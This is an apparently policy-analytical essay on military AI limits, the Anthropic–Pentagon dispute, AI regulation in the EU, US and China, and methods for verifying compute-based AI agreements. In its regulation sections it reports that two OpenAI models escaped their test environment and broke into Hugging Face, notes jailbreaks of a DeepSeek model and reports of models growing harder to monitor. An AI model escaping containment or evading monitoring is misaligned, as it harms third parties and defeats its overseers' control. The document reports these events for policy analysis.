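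Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. The main legal disagreement between the two courts is that Lin treated a stated limit on use as different from sabotage, while the majority in Washington accepted that such a limit could itself make a product unreliable.

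Michael has said that Anthropic is "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This may be consistent with Lin's judgment, which did not cover the designation under the 2018 law. But the Pentagon cannot lawfully use that designation to revive the wider ban on contractors that she struck down.

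Neither case is over. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government appealed against Lin's March order, the appeals court paused that appeal to wait for the ruling in Washington, and the appeal was still open in October. By 20 November, the full court in Washington had not decided whether to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

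### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's argument was about democracy as well as military need. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide what happened to their armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

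This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company, who might change the terms for commercial reasons or under pressure from staff. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company to request an exception in real time. A commander could not sensibly plan an operation around such a call. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

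But the government did not need the blacklist to keep that authority. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The argument from elections also supports Congress's authority at least as much as the Pentagon's. American law does not generally forbid autonomous weapons, and the main limits on them are in the Pentagon's own directive. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the executive branch would largely set its own limits unless Congress legislated.

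### What the case shows about democratic checks

Elected leaders pressed to remove the limits, while a company, a judge in San Francisco and a dissenting judge in Washington resisted. The judges did not simply divide by party. Trump had appointed both judges in the Washington majority, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* noted, but Henderson, who dissented, was also appointed by a Republican president.

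Even Lin's ruling protected Anthropic more than the two limits. The Pentagon could obey it and still drop Claude and buy a model from a company that accepts every lawful use. No judge ordered the Pentagon to keep a person in control of a weapon, because nobody had asked the courts to decide that. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the Washington ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other companies draw the same conclusion, fewer will ask for limits.

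Courts also move more slowly than AI development. Lin blocked the measures within a month, but her final judgment took almost six months, and by late November the law was still unsettled. Anthropic released several new models in that time.

The case forced the government to hand over its records, and the public learned how thin the written justification was, what officials had said in private, and that Anthropic could not access its models once they were deployed. Mishra and colleagues note that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies when asked. A Chinese company probably could not have publicly refused its country's army for months, and if it had refused in private, outsiders might never have known.

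As in the American exits from weapons treaties, the Pentagon acted openly. It demanded that Anthropic remove the two limits and punished the company for refusing. There is no evidence that the Pentagon secretly broke the limits, but Anthropic would have had no way to tell if it had.

### Israel and human review

The best evidence on how closely people review AI-proposed targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel used two systems to process intelligence for targeting. The Gospel suggested buildings to strike, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants.

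In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its wide use after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army denied using a system that identifies terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

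The officers were anonymous, and no outside body has published an audit of the target files. But they were describing their own conduct, so they had little reason to exaggerate, and their accounts agreed on the main points. If they are right, Israel involved a human in each decision but still departed from its stated rule, because 20 seconds is too short for an independent examination. This conduct would not have violated a rule that required only human involvement, like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

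Lavender lengthened the list of targets, but people set the limits that mattered most to civilians. Officers told +972 that in the first weeks, commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its own terms against the Israeli military by cutting off some services to an intelligence unit. It acted after journalists at The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data. Like Anthropic, it depended on others to find out whether a military customer was following its terms.

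### Ukraine and drones that lose their signal

Ukraine has a strong military reason to let drones act alone. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Ukrainian companies responded with software that locks on to an object the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, reported in 2025 that the software could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

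In this arrangement a person still decides what to attack. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call the drone back if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The loss of control is small because it usually lasts only seconds, but it grows as better software lets pilots hand over control from further away.

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had carried out a few attacks in which the software found and struck targets without an operator. Outsiders could not confirm this, and such claims also serve as advertising. Bondar found that full autonomy was still a goal for Ukraine rather than normal practice.

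AI has also helped Ukrainian officers without taking over their decisions. Mishra and colleagues describe how Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which let its forces strike Russian positions precisely during the liberation of Kherson in 2022.

Ukraine is a useful test because it is fighting for survival but relies on partners whose aid depends partly on its reputation. It has gone further than campaigners for a ban would accept, but it has mostly kept people choosing the targets. It is hard to say whether that reflects principle or the limits of cheap software, and the answer will matter more when the software can reliably choose targets by itself.

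### Russia

Russia has told other governments that its armed forces adopted a policy on AI weapons in 2022, and that people remain responsible for what such weapons do. Information about its conduct in Ukraine comes mainly from the Ukrainians. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of a captured Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russia as reckless, and a human pilot may still control a drone with that ability. But the captured hardware shows that Russia had put a computer powerful enough for image recognition into an expendable weapon.

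Russia's worst documented conduct with drones was under full human control. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian operators had deliberately hunted and killed civilians with short-range drones in and around Kherson, and that this amounted to crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims through the drones' cameras. Russia would have complied with a rule requiring such control while breaking a much older rule against killing civilians.

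Outsiders can draw only limited conclusions from compliance with a rule on human control alone. Such a rule is valuable because it guards against machines that make mistakes or escape control, but a government that intends to kill civilians can follow it without changing its plans.

### China

China's public position on military AI calls for safety and for control over the systems in use. Mishra and colleagues found that China had not turned these aims into formal principles like the Pentagon's. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, may have an internal order like Directive 3000.09, but it has not published one. Outsiders therefore have a policy statement but no detailed rule to examine, and China has fought no recent war that would show whether its commanders follow the policy.

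Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of journal articles that Chinese officers and defence engineers had written for each other, in a study published in 2024. The writers worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough for combat, that the PLA lacked good data and adequate testing, and that an enemy could attack its networks. These practical fears about weapons failing fit the expectation from the game models that armed forces want reliability for their own sake, whatever their country's form of government. However, the writers do not set policy, and some may stress problems to win funding.

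In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown examined 343 AI contracts from more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military bodies and defence companies had published in 2020. The PLA was buying AI for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, maintenance and target recognition. Such records show what the PLA wants, but they omit secret purchases and reveal little about when an officer must approve an attack.

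Like other autocratic governments, China's Communist Party has reason to distrust both weapons that act on their own and the officers who would otherwise control them. Chinese military publications have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation or make sound decisions, and Xi has repeatedly purged senior commanders. No public evidence shows whether distrust of the weapons or of the officers has had more influence on the PLA's orders.

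Mishra and colleagues also report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations automatically. This is a training tool and breaks no rule on human control. As in this case, what outsiders can learn about Chinese military AI is mostly about research and very little about operations.

### Why a count of known failures misleads

The evidence on each country comes from a different kind of source. The United States evidence is a 59-page court ruling with internal emails in the record. The evidence on Israel comes from officers who spoke to journalists, and the evidence on Ukraine from companies promoting their products to buyers. The evidence on Russia comes largely from captured drones and war crimes investigators, and the evidence on China from journals and purchase notices. Because the sources differ so much, it would be misleading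 to compare these countries by counting known failures, which would give several for the United States and Israel and almost none for China.

A count of these failures depends partly on how likely each one is to become public, as with secret breaches of weapons treaties. Insiders in an open country can talk to reporters and sue the government, while those in a closed one risk prison. Nobody has measured how much this difference affects the disclosure of military AI failures, so the raw counts can't be used to rank the states.

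A state that publishes strict rules and sometimes fails to meet them may look less compliant than one that publishes only general aims, because critics can check its conduct against specific commitments. Journalists could compare Israel's 20-second reviews with the army's own account of its procedures, and lawyers can check an American weapon against Directive 3000.09. A government that noticed this effect would have a reason to publish less.

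Correcting for the bias does not require assuming the worst of closed states. China could have careful internal rules that it does not disclose, or it could have none. Democracies also keep some information about their armed forces secret. The United States classifies most of its targeting records, and Israel has a military censor.

These differences affect wreckage less, because an enemy can take a drone apart whichever government built it. Ukraine and Russia both recover large numbers of each other's drones. The chips and software inside can show whether a model was able to choose its own targets, but they seldom show whether anyone had ordered it to.

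## Rules for civilian AI in democracies and autocracies

Civilian AI rules are easier to study than military ones because governments publish them. The European Union, the United States and China all have binding rules, but the rules address different dangers. The EU and several American states have passed laws to prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse, while the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises. China's binding rules mostly control what people can read and see, and its guidance on catastrophic harm is voluntary.

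### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Some of these bans apply to governments as well as companies. For example, public authorities may not use AI for social scoring, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only in exceptional cases, such as a search for a missing person.

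Separate duties cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test such models, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. It asks each company to assign four responsibilities for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

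The EU AI Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company offers the same model to the public and to an army, the Act still covers the public version. A targeting model built only for an army falls outside it, so the world's strictest civilian AI law does not require human control of European weapons.

The EU has also postponed a large part of the law. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or controls power grids, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts. The European Parliament's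 *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes for the changes, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

The same law added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The duties for the most powerful models stayed on schedule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and criticizes the changes as mostly cosmetic and only buying time. The delay matters less for preventing catastrophic harm, because it mainly affects rules on fairness, rights and product safety.

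### Europe's first attempts at enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

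The first serious test had already come in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to get their house in order and said that the Act was "fully enforced", Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

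That was an exaggeration. The high-risk rules had just been postponed, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) shows that general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Member states had to name an enforcement contact point by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they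 used. A company that understated this figure could escape the systemic-risk duties, and the Commission has little capacity of its own to check.

### Federal promises and state laws in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalties.

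Congress has debated many replacements. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). One bill, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks but stop states from regulating model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat wrote the draft, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

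In early December the United States still had no general federal law on AI safety, so the binding rules came from the states. The three main laws, in California, New York and Illinois, apply in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's and New York's came first. In July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first to require outside audits.

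| State | In force from | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

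California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a dangerous model can escape before anyone sells it.

California's penalties are small, at up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of tests that its framework promises. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. Under EU law the maximum fine would be about $600 million, so skipping the tests would lose money on average if the chance of paying that fine were above one in 12. A federal bill from Senators Schatz and Warner would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports, or about $91 million for a violation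 lasting a year.

Lobbying helps explain the weak state penalties. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes, after much of the industry opposed it. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. Trump also moved against state AI laws in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

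States can also use older laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and in September announced a subpoena for OpenAI's records, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In the same week, consumer and online safety groups sued five AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

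### What China requires

China has no general AI law either. Its cabinet included one in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Most binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also runs online censorship. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

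A national standard sets out the tests and lists 31 risks. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image as well as terrorism and pornography. A company must ask its model at least 500 forbidden questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company must also ask at least 500 questions that the model should answer, many of them about China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. This second test stops companies from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether.

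Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. These self-reported figures show that it enforces content rules on a scale no Western AI regulator has come near, but they don't measure how many violations it missed.

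China addresses catastrophic harm mainly in its national AI Safety Governance Framework, which official standards bodies revised in September 2025. The framework warns that people could lose control of AI or use it to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends safeguards but is not binding. The registration rules are binding, but they do not apply to a model that a company never offers to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous system for its own use, or for the army, without registering it. California's law does cover internal use, at least on paper.

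### Safety for the public and safety for the Party

Some Chinese controls serve both safety and censorship. A regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market for criticising Xi Jinping could also block one that explains how to grow anthrax. Labels on AI-generated content help people recognise fraud and help censors trace whoever spread a forbidden video. If China decided to test every model for biological risks, it could use the offices, forms and habits of compliance it already has, which the EU and California are still building.

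Training a model to avoid forbidden politics does not make it safe in other ways. In the US government tests that Anthropic cited, a common trick usually got round a DeepSeek model's safeguards. Chinese companies have to satisfy their regulator about political content, but they have had much less reason to spend money on resisting such tricks. The testers ran a copy of the published model, which anyone can download, so the result applies directly to that version. It may exaggerate the danger to users of DeepSeek's own service in China, which has extra filters.

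China also softens its rules under pressure from business. A draft from April 2023 would have required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies complained, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted services that are not open to the public, but it kept the political requirements. Companies can therefore win changes in Beijing, as they do in Brussels, as long as they don't challenge the rules that protect the Party.

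Chinese courts have enforced the law against AI companies too. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable for images that copied Ultraman, a Japanese television hero. This was a commercial dispute, as Ginsburg would expect, and no Chinese court has stopped the state from using AI to watch its citizens.

Democratic governments sometimes impose political rules on AI too. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which requires federal agencies to buy only models that the administration considers free of ideological bias. The order applies only to government purchases, so American companies can still sell other models to everyone else, whereas the Chinese rules cover everything that the public can use.

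### What developers publish about their tests

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, asks outside experts to grade companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek all received a D, and Alibaba, also Chinese, came last with a D−. The top three companies were all American-owned, but below them the grades of American and Chinese companies barely differed.

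These grades depend heavily on what companies publish. In its July 2025 index, the Institute noted that Chinese firms are subject to binding rules and that public promises about safety are less common in their business culture. A Chinese firm with a poor grade may therefore have tested its model thoroughly and shown the results to a regulator, or it may have done no such tests. Foreigners cannot tell which, because the Chinese regulator does not publish what companies submit.

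Some Chinese work on catastrophic risk is public. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of advanced models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually publish such results on the day of release, when the results can still influence whether people use the model.

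Publishing test results doesn't prove that a model is safe either. OpenAI publishes long test reports, and its models still broke into Hugging Face. Uuk writes that the Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, outsiders will learn less than they used to from even honest test reports.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

International statements on civilian AI bind nobody, but they show which governments are willing to name the dangers in public.

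| Date | Text | Who signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | – |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China, which attended |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 signatories, including China | United States, Britain |
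| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations, including China and the United States | – |

The governments at Bletchley warned that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. More governments signed later texts, partly because signing committed them to less. The New Delhi declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, so the United States' return as a signatory is weak evidence of its view of safety rules.

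In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) traces the same change among the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, wealthy democracies. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers that covered biological threats and self-replicating models. Kraus found that the group's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". The statement's main concerns were power grids and the risk of missing out on the technology. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that year, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its institute.

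A word count is a crude measure, and Kraus acknowledges that several of these institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities. But he also found substantive changes. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law, and Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate rejected the proposal to block state laws 99 to 1 in July 2025.

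Trump and Xi restated their positions on AI rules at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He had already asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

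Trump and Xi differed less than the headlines suggested. Trump said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, and according to the Chinese account, he also called for cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safeguards, but China's Foreign Ministry described no specific mechanism. Xi also has a strategic reason to want global rules, because the United States leads in AI and a common limit would restrict it more. His speeches are evidence of what China would sign, but China's own rules on catastrophic harm remain voluntary, which suggests that it has not yet accepted such restrictions itself.

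### Whether public dispute makes rules more reliable

Kraus gives good reasons to think that democracies regulate AI unreliably. He attributes much of the retreat from regulation to Trump's election, but France reversed its position before that. It proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later. Between those two events, the French company Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its founders, a former digital minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Governments and lobbies can both undo a democracy's rules, and the incentive to do so grows as AI becomes more profitable.

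China's registration rules, by contrast, have been in force since 2023 without a comparable reversal. A foreign government could predict with some confidence that a Chinese chatbot will still refuse next year to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But the rules are stable because they serve the Communist Party's interest in its own survival, so their stability is little evidence of how China would treat a burdensome limit on training or testing.

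But there is also good evidence that open dispute makes democratic rules more reliable. Journalists, judges and legislators learned about the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, and by November OpenAI faced questions from Brussels and a lawsuit from California. Even the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for its limits on military use went before judges. Elections can restore rules as well as remove them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement for the same reason.

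Democracies have been bad at keeping the same AI rules in place for long, but outsiders can usually see when a rule changes and can often find out when a company breaks one. In China, content rules are stable and the regulator enforces them vigorously, but outsiders have almost no way to learn whether a laboratory hid a dangerous accident. A foreign partner would therefore have to prepare for the United States to repeal a safety rule openly, much as it has left treaties, and for China to leave one formally in place while concealing a breach.

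Divided power gives the American rules some protection. Trump ended Biden's reporting order on his own, but he would need a court or Congress to remove California's law. The EU's AI Act is harder still to reverse quickly, since the European Parliament and the member states must agree, although they delayed the high-risk rules within about eight months of the Commission proposing this. China has no comparable institution that could stop the Party leadership from dropping a safety rule or force it to adopt one.

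## Checking compliance without trust

Even when no court or legislature can make a government follow a safety rule, other governments can try to catch it cheating. If they could do so reliably and in time, they would not need to trust it. Verification comes closest to that standard for large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips, and is furthest from it for human control of weapons.

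### When cheating stops paying

Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, P the penalty it suffers if others detect it, and q the chance of detection. Cheating brings G with probability 1 − q and costs P with probability q, so on average it is worth (1 − q)G − qP. It does not pay when

q > G/(G + P).

If G is 3 and P is 2, the chance of detection must exceed 60 per cent. If P rises to 9, the chance only has to exceed 25 per cent, so a heavy penalty can make up for weak inspections.

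The formula assumes that detection comes early enough to deny the cheater its gain. If a state keeps G even after it is caught, it is deterred only if qP exceeds G. With a G of 3 and a P of 2, even certain detection would fail to deter it, and with a P of 9 the threshold for q would rise to 33 per cent. Inspectors with a 20 per cent chance of finding a project each year have a 36 per cent chance of finding it within two years and a 67 per cent chance within five, so they might deter a slow project but not a quick one.

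In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) treat the collapse of the agreement as the penalty for cheating, because both sides then race, though the cheater has a head start. If mutual compliance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. Quick detection helps deter cheating by keeping the head start short.

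A partner's values still matter because they affect G and P. A leader who wants dominance has a higher G, and a personalist ruler who can make the population bear the cost of sanctions has a lower P. With verification, other governments don't have to judge whether a partner is honest, but they still have to judge how badly it wants to win. They can allow for error by assuming the worst, though this requires better detection. If P is 9, planning for a G of 9 instead of 3 raises the chance of detection they need from 25 to 50 per cent.

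### The main methods

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify because advanced AI requires it. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing matches its owner's description and checking that no large-scale computing goes undeclared.

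*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they need. A state can use some of them, such as satellites, on its own. Others require the host country to admit inspectors, or require an agreement about the hardware.

| Method | What it can detect | How a cheater might evade it | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggling, or hiding older stock | Buyers and locations | Partial records exist |
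| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, or sites inside factories | Industrial power use | Usable now for large sites |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Working at sites inspectors don't know about | Equipment and layout | Usable now if the host agrees |
| Re-running samples of work | False records of what a cluster computed | Leaving work out of the records | Models, code and users' data | Needs more development |
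| Devices built into chips | Where a chip is and what it computes | Tampering, or a flaw planted in the design | Potentially all that the chip processes | Years away for new designs |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Using a small, loyal staff | Unrelated secrets that staff know | Usable now |

### Finding the chips

Tracking would start at the factory, where inspectors could register each new AI chip and then follow it to a declared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory these chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all advanced processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers tracking chips more reliable than searching for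 secret data centres, partly because developers can spread one training run over many sites.

Chips already sold are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The two expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. American sales records do not show where those chips ended up, so a complete count would depend on Beijing declaring hardware that it obtained in breach of American controls.

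Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a program trained to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

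Electricity data may reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s uses as much power as 20 American households, day and night. Most businesses use far less at night than during the day. In a sample of larger commercial buildings, under 1 per cent had such a steady load.

A careful cheater could put the cluster behind the meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much power. To find it, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of possible hosts. If a project has 100 hidden sites, visiting 3 per cent of all possible hosts gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For the same chance, inspectors must visit 26 per cent if there are ten sites and 95 per cent if there is only one. Splitting a project across more sites therefore makes it easier to catch through random inspections,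 even though each site is harder to notice. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the United States would need around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency carries out.

There is a precedent in British Columbia, where by the early 2010s about 4,000 cannabis farms were stealing electricity, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. The power company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing the electricity flowing into each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded. Parshall is mainly concerned with private cheaters and leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. The growers did not control the power company, but a cheating government could falsify the grid's records, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters.

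### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out one way to do it without showing the owner's secrets to a rival:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables record the traffic between machines and compute a short code from each piece of data. The code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them.
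2. The foreign verifier receives the codes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later the verifier picks some codes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers.
4. Those computers check the data against the codes and repeat the work to see whether it gives the recorded result.
5. The verifier receives only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, for example that the work used a permitted model.

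Inspectors must also rule out work that never entered the records. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verified records cover only 7.1 million, about 140 chips could have spent the whole month on unrecorded work. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate how much computing a site did.

Cruder measures limit what a data centre can do instead of examining its work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds wiping the machines' memory every few minutes. It estimates that such measures would take about a year to install and that developers would need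 at least another year to find ways around them, assuming AI does not greatly speed up that research.

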